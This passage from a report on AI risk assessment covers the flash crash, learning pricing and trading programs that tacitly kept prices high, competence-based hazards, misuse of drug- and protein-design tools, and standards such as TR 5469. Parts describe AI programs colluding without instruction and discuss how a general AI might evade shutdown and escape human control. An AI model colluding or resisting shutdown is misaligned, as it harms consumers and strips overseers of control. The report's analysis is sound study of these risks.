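| Escape potential and likeness to a person | 1 and 0 | It can only send orders, and nobody talks to it |

Four of the rules apply. The fund should monitor the program, simplify what surrounds it, add conventional safeguards, and take the security and training measures for level 2. This is good advice, and the most useful conventional safeguard would probably be fixed limits on how fast the program may sell and at how low a price.

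The L2 score makes much less sense. It means low damage limited to the program's users, and the program receives it because trading uses very little energy. Yet a market crash can hurt people with no connection to the fund. The energy scale suits chemical plants, where stored energy causes most of the damage. It fails even in one of Williams and Yampolskiy's own examples, where a spacecraft's life-support system scores L2 although they put its maximum damage at four lives and more than $10 billion.

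### Testing the method

Different assessors could easily disagree about these scores. If a second assessor rates the knowledge gap as large instead of medium, the trading program moves from L2 to M4, and its possible victims change from its users to future generations. Changing the gap from small to medium has no effect, because those two columns are identical. The accident-risk table is less sensitive, since six of its nine cells trigger the same rule. Assessors who disagree about whether a risk is high or catastrophic will therefore get the same advice.

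The rule recommends more central control, but Williams and Yampolskiy also say that centralising a system makes it less complex and more tightly coupled. An assessor who follows the rule might only move the system to a different part of the table.

Maximum damage is hardest to estimate when other safeguards exist. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a component that controls cooling in a nuclear plant. One analyst might count only a lost day of production, because a backup exists. Another might assume that the backup also fails and count the loss of the core. A third might assume that the containment building fails too and count harm to millions of people.

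They tried the method on a robot vacuum cleaner, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Tay had posted hate speech in 2016 after users manipulated it, so they already knew the outcome when they assessed it. With hindsight, they scored HAL's escape potential at 2, but before the fictional accident it would have been 0 because HAL's engineers called it perfectly safe. The score relies on the makers' opinion, so it is least reliable when they are wrong. HAL's other scores would still have triggered the level 2 safeguards, which supports a rule that needs only one high score.

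The vacuum cleaner was the only one of the three that had not yet failed when they assessed it, so it was the only real test of the method. The method failed, because the accident with the sleeper's hair did more damage than they had estimated. They say in a footnote that the accident happened after they wrote the assessment, but the newspaper report they cite dates from 2015, six years before they published. Searching for past accidents would have improved the estimate more than imagining an adversary did.

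Williams and Yampolskiy say that applying the framework to real problems would show where it helps. Researchers could test it with fairly little effort by having several people score the same systems separately, to see whether they agree, and by checking whether systems with high scores go on to have more accidents. The 2021 paper reports neither test, so its numbers are best treated as prompts for discussion.

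### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by about 9 per cent, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. A few shares briefly traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September.

According to the regulators, an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule is normally cautious, because high volume usually means plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. In one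 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more.

The selling program sped up because trading volume rose, even though there were few new buyers. Under a 9 per cent rule, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If the fast traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new buyers have arrived. Other automated systems were designed to pause when prices moved strangely. They did so as prices fell, and the market lost still more buyers.

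Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later examined the trading records and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading during the crash. The selling program is a weaker example of a sound system, since a limit on price or time would have been an obvious precaution. The cause of the crash is still disputed. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the same market, including on that day, with orders he meant to cancel, and experts disagree about how much he contributed.

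None of this required much intelligence. A program that sells a fixed share of the volume scores 0 for autonomy on Williams and Yampolskiy's scale, but its risk is still catastrophic according to the coupling table. The crash therefore supports the part of their method they took from Perrow, but gives little support to their claim that intelligence and creativity bring new dangers.

### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

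Programs that learn can also interact in ways that cause steady harm without a crash. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each sold a similar product that cost 1 to make. Normal competition would have brought the price to about 1.47, while sellers acting together as a monopoly would have charged about 1.9.

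The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each could choose from 15 prices and took account of both sellers' prices in the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It kept a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 values, one for each price in each situation. After charging price a in situation s and earning profit π, it updated one value:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × best Q in the next situation).

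Here α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and δ, set at 0.95, determines how much future profit counts. At first the programs mostly chose prices at random, but over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest value. Neither program had instructions to cooperate or any way to communicate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as a profit gain,

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

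which is 0 per cent under full competition and 100 per cent under perfect collusion. They ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions.

| Simulated market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, strongly varying demand | 70% |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |

In the first case, their demand formula implies profits about 44 per cent above the competitive level.

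High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting pays. The researchers therefore waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other responded by cutting its own. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it typically dropped 13 per cent, to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lost money overall.

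Some invented figures show why undercutting doesn't pay. Suppose each seller earns 10 a round at the high price. A seller that undercuts earns 14 once, then 5 in each of two rounds of low prices. With δ at 0.95, three rounds at the high price are worth

10 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.95² × 10 ≈ 28.5,

while undercutting brings in

14 + 0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 5 ≈ 23.3.

Economists call this response to a price cut a punishment, although the programs only follow their tables. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the discount factor δ to 0.35, so that later losses counted for little, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent. Rounding to the 15 permitted prices could account for up to 12 of those 16 percentage points. This is strong evidence that these punishments kept prices high in their market.

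### Trading programs

Coordination is harder in financial markets, because traders see only a price affected by many people's orders. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated two Q-learning programs that receive an asset's end-of-round value in advance. Other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price from the total of all orders.

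A simplified version shows what the two programs could gain. Suppose the asset is worth 12 more than its starting price, and every unit that either program buys raises the price by 1. If each buys x units, each makes a profit of

(12 − 2x) × x.

When they compete, each buys 4 units and makes 16. If both bought only 3, each would make 18. But if only one buys 3, the other does best by buying 4.5, which earns it 20.25 and leaves the first with 13.5, less than it makes when they compete.

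When there was little random trading, the programs achieved about 75 per cent of the possible gain, which raised their profits by only about 10 per cent because even a perfect cartel would earn just an eighth more in this market. To see how the programs sustained this gain, Dou and colleagues disturbed the price with unexpected orders from the random traders. A disturbance equal to 0.25 per cent of a program's usual order had no effect on average. After disturbances of 2.5 per cent or more, both programs traded aggressively for about two rounds before holding back again, because the price had become their signal that one of them might have stopped cooperating.

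Heavy random trading makes the price useless as a signal, but the programs still ended up holding back, for a different reason. Suppose that cautious trading reliably earns 5. Aggressive trading earns 6 on average, but chance can add or subtract 50. A program with the correct estimate of 6 for aggressive trading, and α at 0.1, has one unlucky round. Leaving future profits aside, its estimate becomes

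0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−44) = 1.

The program now rates aggressive trading below cautious trading and rarely trades aggressively again, so the error stays. A lucky round would have raised the estimate to 11, but the program would then have kept trading aggressively, and the results would have brought the estimate back down. When both programs make the mistake of underrating aggressive trading, both profit. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

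Both mechanisms harmed the rest of the simulated market. Prices reflected the asset's true value less accurately, and it became harder to trade without moving them.

### How realistic the experiments are

Learning was slow in both experiments. With typical settings, the pricing programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues point out that profits began to rise much earlier, and that companies can train programs in simulators before using them. The trading programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At a thousand rounds a second, the lower figure would take less than one trading day and the higher one more than eight years of trading.

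Training in a simulator gives programs only limited help in coordinating with new partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, because each original pair had settled on its own pattern. It then returned almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Real competitors would probably also use different kinds of program, which Calvano and colleagues say could make coordination harder.

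The comparison with people is also missing. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, left out studies that only simulate collusion with learning programs, because such studies may show which markets make collusion easy for anyone. In older laboratory experiments, human sellers often kept prices high in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours. The programs were better at keeping prices high, but in some later experiments, groups of three or four people matched them.

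Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", arguing that it means having a secret agreement. Dou and colleagues state that their programs have no agreement or intent. Brown's point about language is fair, and it matters in law because competition authorities mostly look for agreements. The "artificial stupidity" result also isn't collusion by Calvano and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires a response to price cuts. But other traders get worse prices whether or not the behavior counts as collusion.

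The experiments show convincingly that simple learning programs can reach these outcomes without anyone planning them, but they are much weaker evidence about how often this happens in real markets. They fit Williams and Yampolskiy's claim about creativity better than the flash crash does, because the programs found a strategy that nobody gave them. The safeguards that Williams and Yampolskiy's method recommends at level 2 would probably miss this strategy. Security measures against a weak adversary are designed to catch a program that breaks its limits, and these programs only set prices and placed orders, as their owners wanted.

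### One product at a time

A company that assesses its own program can miss all of these effects. It normally tests the program in a market where the other participants behave as they did in the past, but in practice they will react to the program, and some may be learning too. A short test of one of the trained pricing programs against an unfamiliar rival would have shown a profit gain of about 20 per cent instead of 85, because the pattern depended on both programs having trained together. The program would also have met its specification, which was to make money.

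No company has the information for a wider assessment, since competitors don't share their software. Even STPA needs a diagram of who controls what, and nobody can draw a complete one for a market. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could obtain companies' pricing programs and test them together in a copy of the market. That is more practical than investigating people's private intentions, although an authority would have to repeat the test whenever a company retrained its program.

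For sudden crashes, exchanges use safeguards that don't depend on understanding any of the programs. A trading halt loosens the coupling. In Williams and Yampolskiy's terms, it lengthens the time delay from milliseconds to minutes, so people can see what is happening and correct it. Even a very short halt can help. During the flash crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the index contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed.

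The market-wide trading halts in the United States did not take effect that day, because they required a fall of at least 10 per cent. Regulators later lowered the thresholds. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the rest of the day. Separate limits pause trading in a single share if its price moves too far within a few minutes. The 7 per cent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

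Trading halts can also worsen a fall, which fits Perrow's warning about safety devices that add interactions of their own. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The thresholds were so close that traders had a reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before a second one left them unable to sell. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended the rule.

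A halt does not help when prices stay steadily too high, because nothing triggers it. Changing the market's rules is also risky if Dou and colleagues are right about their two mechanisms. In their simulations, more random trading made it harder for the programs to coordinate through the price, but it strengthened the learning error that made them trade cautiously. A regulator who made prices less informative to disrupt the coordination might therefore worsen the learning error.

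## Harm from systems that work, and how severe it can be

The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied raised prices by working well, but safety engineers more often study machines that work badly. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) distinguish these two kinds of hazard. A hazard is incompetence-based when a system's errors or limits make it fail at something people want, and competence-based when the system succeeds at something people don't want.

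### Doing the job too well

Uber's test car in Tempe shows the first kind, because its software kept mislabelling a pedestrian. An invented example shows the second. A learned program decides when a million home batteries charge, and its objective is to keep their owners' electricity bills low. When the price drops suddenly, it starts charging every battery at once. At 5 kilowatts each, the batteries add 5 million kilowatts of demand within seconds, about the output of five nuclear reactors. The grid has enough spare capacity for this on most nights, but it may not on a very cold one, causing a blackout.

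Nothing in this system has failed in Khlaaf's sense, since every part still performs its required function. An FMEA of the program would therefore not list the blackout. Performance tests wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the batteries fill up and the bills fall. A less capable program that started the batteries at scattered times would save less money but be safer for the grid.

Wisakanto and colleagues point out that the usual measures of AI performance, such as accuracy and robustness, count errors. To find competence-based hazards, assessors have to consider the many ways a system could succeed and ask which would hurt somebody. This search is much larger, and nobody can list all the answers in advance.

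The boundary between the two kinds of hazard depends on what the engineers have required. If they add the rule "never raise demand by more than 500,000 kilowatts a minute", the same surge becomes an ordinary failure to meet a requirement. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that one could describe every harm as a flaw in the specification, but still find the distinction useful for directing attention. The distinction also helps engineers choose among older methods. An STPA team that listed "a regional blackout" as a loss would identify the charging surge without assuming that a part had broken. Methods centred on failure therefore miss competence-based hazards, but other safety engineering methods can find them.

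Many accidents combine the two. Cruise's robotaxi carried out its pull-over manoeuvre properly but was wrong about where the pedestrian was. Wisakanto and colleagues think such combinations are common in AI because its skills are uneven, so a system can plan very well and still have a blind spot. They also expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms. That is plausible for very capable systems, but most of the road deaths and injuries described earlier came from errors.

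### Accidents, misuse and attacks

A system can also do harm because somebody wants it to. Safety analysis usually covers only foreseeable misuse, which is what ordinary users will predictably do even though the designers didn't intend it. For example, a driver may stop watching the road because the car steers itself, or a chemist may skip a test because a program predicted that a molecule is harmless. Security analysis, by contrast, assumes an adversary who wants to cause harm and will look for a way to do it.

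As KataGo's losses showed, a failure rate measured in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often a system will fail against an adversary. Unlike a fire, an adversary also reacts to defences. A better lock on the front door may send a burglar to the window. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current models of AI risk show one likely attack against one set of defences. Real attackers and defenders adjust to each other, sometimes within hours. A year-old estimate of how often an attack succeeds may therefore be wrong, whereas a safety engineer can often reuse a year-old estimate of how often a pump leaks.

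For misuse, the useful question is how much the AI adds to what people could do without it, which researchers call uplift. Jackson and colleagues describe models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that divide uplift into four parts: the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage when it does. If AI raised each of these by half, expected damage would rise to

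1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5

times its old level, although no single increase looks dramatic. The four may not rise together, however. If AI mostly brings in beginners, there will be more attackers but the average attacker may succeed less often.

### Design tools for molecules and proteins

Programs that design molecules and proteins show why a narrow system may need both kinds of analysis. A drug company wants its program to predict toxicity accurately so that it can discard dangerous candidates. Inaccurate predictions are an incompetence-based hazard, which the company reduces by improving the program. But a program that predicts toxicity more accurately is also more useful for finding poisons, so the same improvement increases the competence-based hazard.

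Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues demonstrated this in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). Some of them worked for a small American drug company that had been invited to speak at a Swiss conference on technologies relevant to chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, they had the company's software look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers admitted that they had never thought about how someone might misuse their work.

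Nobody made the molecules that the experiment generated on a computer, and some may be impossible to make or less toxic than predicted. Anyone who tried to make them would need controlled materials, equipment and skilled chemists, and would then have to work out how to handle and use the product. A longer list of candidates doesn't remove those obstacles, and dangerous compounds were already known. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a narrow tool can succeed at a harmful task, but weak evidence about how much it would help someone carry out an attack. It is also four years old, and design tools have improved a great deal since.

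A later study tested one of the practical barriers, the software that DNA synthesis companies use to compare each order with sequences of known concern. AI tools can now design variants of known proteins that this software may not recognise but that might work like the originals. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), published in *Science*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and ran them through four screening programs. The programs detected the natural proteins well but missed many of the redesigned ones.

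The researchers handled this the way computer-security experts handle a newly discovered software flaw. They told the makers of the screening programs in confidence, helped them develop updates, and published only afterwards. They restricted the most sensitive details to approved researchers. After the updates, the programs flagged on average 97 per cent of the variants judged most likely to keep their function.

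Ordinary engineering worked well here, since a test exposed a weakness and a repair removed most of it. But "most likely to keep their function" was a computer's prediction, and the team made none of the proteins to check it. The 97 per cent average is also a better guide to how screening handles chance orders than to how it handles a determined adversary, so screening can't be the only barrier. It covers only orders placed with companies that use it, and its makers will have to repeat the testing and repair as the design tools improve.

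Recent assessments of biological AI tools disagree more about how soon the tools' abilities will matter than about what those abilities are. In March 2025, the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* concluded that existing tools could help design fairly simple biological molecules but that none could design a new virus from scratch. Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete viruses, some of which worked. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the team had left viruses that infect people out of the AI's training data. Even so, the result made the March conclusion about virus design look less secure.

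The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, assessed 57 leading tools. It placed 13 in the group with the greatest potential for misuse, and eight of those were fully open for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a wider survey of 375 biological tools, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. The index rates potential for misuse rather than recording harm, and a tool with no safeguards may also have no dangerous use. But the findings show that developers of specialised tools have rarely carried out a security analysis.

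A specialised tool usually can't refuse a request. A chatbot's developer can train it to decline questions about weapons, but a program that takes in numbers and returns a molecular structure receives no information about why the user wants that structure. Developers can instead leave the most dangerous data out of training, limit who may use the riskiest tools and check the outputs. Laboratories and suppliers can check the designs again before anyone makes them.

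The need for an expert to run such tools and interpret the results has been one limit on their misuse. General-purpose models may reduce that need. By mid-2026, several developers of these models reported that they could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. Assessing a design tool alone will therefore miss part of the risk if people can get expert guidance from a different system.

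### Whether narrowness limits the harm

These tools are central to a dispute about how bad an accident or attack involving narrow AI could be. Much of the disagreement comes from treating loss of control and large-scale harm as the same thing, though either can happen without the other. People lose control of a system when they can no longer stop or correct it, and harm is large-scale when it reaches a great many people.

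| | People can stop the system | People can't stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Limited harm | A robotaxi blocks a junction | A factory robot keeps moving after someone presses its stop button |
| Large-scale harm | Someone misuses a design tool to make a weapon | A general AI evades every attempt to shut it down |

The argument that narrowness limits harm mostly concerns loss of control. Yampolskiy, who later wrote the 2021 paper with Williams, compared AI safety with computer security in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). The paper rates failures of narrow AI as about as serious as ordinary security breaches, which companies repair and survive, but a single failure of a superintelligent general system might make recovery impossible.

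*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) likewise links irreversible loss of human control to "generalist" agents, which plan, pursue goals and can do almost any task a person can. To escape human control, a system would probably need to find out that people intend to stop it, work out how to prevent them and act on the plan. A program that only predicts protein shapes can't do any of this, however accurate it becomes.

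In another version of the argument, the danger of losing control grows when a system combines autonomy, generality and skill. AlphaFold has only skill, and a robotic lawnmower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have both but lack generality. Researchers who leave such cars out of their work on general-purpose AI regard the risk of losing control of them as negligible. This seems right if it means that a car won't try to prevent people from switching it off, but it doesn't follow that the cars can do little damage.

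In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue for specialised models on computer security grounds. General models learn from huge, mixed datasets, in which it is hard to spot private information or text planted to corrupt the model. They also tend to have more parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. This makes them harder to protect against planted data, because honest examples then vary so much that a malicious one doesn't stand out.

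Their argument about permissions is more convincing. Engineers can divide a large system into modules with one job each, test every module separately and give it only the access its job requires. A module that sorts medical scans needs the scans and a processor, but not the internet or a camera. If someone takes it over, the damage is limited to what the module can reach. Security engineers call this "least privilege", and it works much like a fallback that limits a controller's authority.

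El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system specialised if outsiders can ask it to do only a few things, but they note that such a system may still have trillions of parameters, in which case their argument about parameters doesn't apply. They also accept that a module with few permissions can be very dangerous if people or other programs act on its output without checking it. A recommendation program only suggests what to watch or read, but it can spread hatred if millions of people follow its suggestions. An assistant that answers email automatically can pass a malicious message on to everyone who writes to it.

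The opposing argument is based on what a narrow system controls. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith discusses specialisation mainly as a way to make AI safer, but he doesn't think it is enough on its own. Some specialised work is dangerous in itself, such as research that could lead to weapons. Some systems run infrastructure that millions of people depend on. Several specialised systems can also achieve together what none of them could alone, much as a company can build an airliner that no single employee knows how to build.

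Carlsmith is mainly concerned with systems that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them carry those plans out. His argument gives little reason to expect a system that designs molecules to seek power. But it does show that when work is divided among narrow systems, the combined system may not be narrow, particularly if another AI system coordinates them.

The comparison with computer security can also support the view that systems without general intelligence can cause severe harm, because some security breaches are very damaging. NotPetya, malicious software that used no AI, spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate.

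The possible scale of harm depends on what a system's output reaches, and the number of tasks the system can do is a poor guide to that. If a faulty update caused every car in a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis to kill one person before anyone could stop it, the number of cars would limit the deaths to about 4,000. The charging program has a simpler task than driving, but it could affect everyone on the same grid, perhaps tens of millions of people. A dangerous design has no such natural limit, because people can copy it and use it far from the machine that produced it.

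Both sides can then be right. Narrowness is good protection against a system escaping human control, at least while nobody combines the system with more general ones, but much weaker protection against large-scale harm. Nobody has yet recorded a catastrophe from a narrow AI system, so the case that one could cause such harm rests on demonstrations, comparisons with other technologies and reasoning about what could happen.

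### Estimating the risk

Nuclear engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment to reason about disasters that hadn't happened yet. Analysts identify what could go wrong, then estimate how likely it is and how bad it would be. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the method's first large-scale use. Analysts can't measure how often a reactor core melts, but they can estimate how often a pipe breaks, then how often the emergency cooling fails when a pipe has broken, and so on. They combine fault trees with event trees, which work forwards from a first mishap to its possible outcomes.

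Wisakanto and colleagues think the method must change for AI because a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and because an AI system may find new ways to fail. They compare it to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. That comparison fits systems that keep learning or make their own plans better than it fits a narrow program that stopped learning before release. They designed their framework for general-purpose AI, although their workbook gives AlphaFold 2 as an example of a system to enter.

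An assessor using the workbook begins with four aspects of the system: what it can do, what specialised knowledge it has, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each aspect in turn, the assessor imagines the highest level plausible for this system and asks what harm becomes possible. Access is the obvious aspect to examine for the charging program, because the program can disturb a grid if it controls a million batteries but not if it controls only 100.

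The assessor then writes each scenario as a chain of events and considers both competence and incompetence as causes. The assessor gives each outcome one of six severity levels, which, unlike Williams and Yampolskiy's maximum-damage score, always comes with a likelihood. Likelihoods fall into bands, most of them ten times less likely than the one above, and a table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The last column below gives the risk level for a likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

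| Severity | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash | 2 |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash | 3 |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina | 4 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War | 5 |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War | 6 |
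| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war | 8 |

The risk levels roughly follow the expected number of deaths. A 1 in 20 chance of killing 700 people (35 expected deaths) and a 1 in 20 million chance of killing 500 million (25 expected deaths) both get level 6.

The damage column equates 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, which looks like a slip. Four of the other five levels equate each death with $10 million, which would make the figure $400 billion. A blackout costing $50 billion counts as "devastating" at the published threshold but would count only as "severe" if the threshold were $400 billion.

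### One chain, worked through

An assessor might ask how likely the charging program is to cause a blackout that kills at least 20 people within a year. All the numbers here are invented.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The batteries all start at once on a very cold night | 0.3 |
| If so, the grid's reserve is too small | 0.1 |
| If so, the blackout spreads across the region | 0.2 |
| If so, it lasts long enough to kill at least 20 people | 0.1 |

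The chance of the whole chain is

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0006,

or about 1 in 1,700. With severity 2, that gives risk level 3.

Every probability after the first has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The grid's reserve might be too small on one night in 100 over the year, but on one very cold night in ten, because heating uses so much power. An assessor who used the yearly figure for a very cold night would get an answer ten times too low. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, although this assumption is rarely justified. Correcting it is laborious because the number of pairs that might be linked grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten.

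The estimate is also very sensitive to its inputs. Suppose each of the four probabilities could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all four are too low, the true chance is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.049,

or about 1 in 20. If all four are too high, it is about 1 in 135,000. The risk level could then be anything from 1 to 5. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, so a ninefold error either way is more typical if they are independent, which still leaves levels 2 to 4. But one assessor who is optimistic about the grid's reserve may well be optimistic about how far a blackout would spread.

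A more detailed chain of steps may describe the accident better, but each new step needs another estimate, and the workshop participants doubted that the available data could support much detail. A long calculation can then look more accurate than a short one while depending on more guesses.

Wisakanto and colleagues try to limit these problems by using broad bands instead of exact figures and by requiring assessors to record the reasons for each estimate. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons, and the workbook uses the highest estimate that still seems justified. This guards against complacency and makes mistakes easier to find. The method can't supply missing evidence, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that two teams may get different results.

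Checking the answer against events is harder still. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with past floods, but the disasters described in these models of AI risk haven't happened. Waiting wouldn't help either, because by the rule of three it would take 5,000 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than 0.0006 a year. Wisakanto and colleagues had risk specialists review the framework, but they describe an early version that was in its first user tests. Jackson and colleagues call the framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto co-wrote their report, so this isn't an independent verdict.

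### Scenarios that nobody lists

Even perfect probabilities would cover only the scenarios on the list. That list might omit the batteries damaging the grid by all stopping at once, or a rival company's program reacting to the same price. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current estimates are best read as lower limits on the total risk. A lower limit can show that a system is too dangerous to use, but not that it is safe enough, which is what a regulator usually needs to know.

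As with STPA, the list is much harder to complete for a program that designs molecules than for one that only switches batteries on and off. The assessor can still write a chain that treats the design as a single step and focuses on what people would have to do with it, since most of the practical barriers are in those actions.

The way the workbook combines scenarios can hide risk as well. For each group of aspects, it reports the highest risk level of any single scenario. Suppose the charging program had 50 separate ways to cause a fatal blackout, each with a chance of 0.0006 a year. The chance that at least one would happen is

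1 − 0.9994⁵⁰ ≈ 3 per cent,

which would be risk level 5, but the report card would show level 3. A separate table counts all the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the problem, though a hurried one might look only at the card.

Probabilistic assessment is more dependable for comparing remedies. If the company makes each battery wait a random time before charging, and this cuts the first probability in the chain from 0.3 to 0.03, the risk from that chain falls tenfold whatever the other three numbers are. A remedy that only halves the chance of a long blackout is clearly weaker. The workshop participants made a similar point about using several models, which may give widely different estimates of the expected damage but still rank the remedies in the same order. The engineers could choose the random delay with some confidence without knowing whether the remaining risk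 was 1 in 17,000 or 1 in 200.

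## Standards, certification and safety cases

A public authority decides whether an airliner or a medical device may go into service, while the manufacturer often makes that decision for a factory machine, working to a published standard. Both need agreed rules about what counts as evidence. Most of the older rules assume that engineers wrote the software and can explain every part of it. Regulators and standards bodies are now adapting those rules to components built with machine learning, faster in some industries than in others.

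### Industrial equipment

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main attempt to connect AI with IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment. TR 5469 covers three uses of AI, which the reactor can illustrate.

| Use of AI | Example in the reactor | What engineers have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a safety function | A learned model decides when to shut the reactor down | The model itself is reliable enough |
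| In equipment that a conventional safety function protects | The learned controller sets the valve, and relays cut off the raw material at 90°C | The relays work whatever the controller does |
| As a tool for designing a safety function | A program proposes the shutdown temperature | The temperature is right, whatever proposed it |

A learned model is hardest to justify inside the safety function. Engineers can show that a model covers a process well enough if scientists understand that process, but people often turn to machine learning because nobody does. ISO/IEC also warns that further training on everyday data can make a model give too little weight to rare but critical conditions, and that a model which keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour its engineers tested.

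TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into six levels. At level A1, AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety system. At A2, it works inside one without making the decisions, for instance by diagnosing a worn relay. B1 and B2 draw the same distinction for AI that helps to develop a safety system. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D is for AI that can't affect it because engineers have kept the two apart. Engineers then consider whether the technology is simple enough to meet existing standards, needs extra methods to fill the gaps, or has gaps that no known methods can adequately fill.

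A lot can depend on the choice of level. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes models that predict how leaking hydrogen will spread, to show an operator where the danger is. Because a separate, conventional system shuts the plant down in an emergency, the paper puts the models at level D, where ordinary safety measures are sufficient and the models may keep learning in service. But the operator still relies on the models, and may send a colleague into the room if a prediction is wrongly reassuring. The shutdown can't remove hydrogen that has already leaked, so level C looks like the safer classification.

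TR 5469 is also narrow in scope. It deals with AI only in guards, one of the three remedies in IEC 61508 alongside safer design and information for users. A learned controller that keeps the reactor at 70°C instead of 88°C makes the plant safer but is not a guard, and TR 5469 offers no method for claiming credit for that reduction in risk.

TR 5469 contains information rather than requirements, so a manufacturer can follow it but can't be certified against it. Its successor, TS 22440, will have requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will also cover AI that helps to verify safety functions, which TR 5469's scope doesn't include. Voting on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026.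 The hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as under development in October.

### Cars

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements two road vehicle standards, ISO 26262 on malfunctions and ISO 21448 on weaknesses in systems that work as intended. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole, the parts without AI, and any ordinary code around a model.

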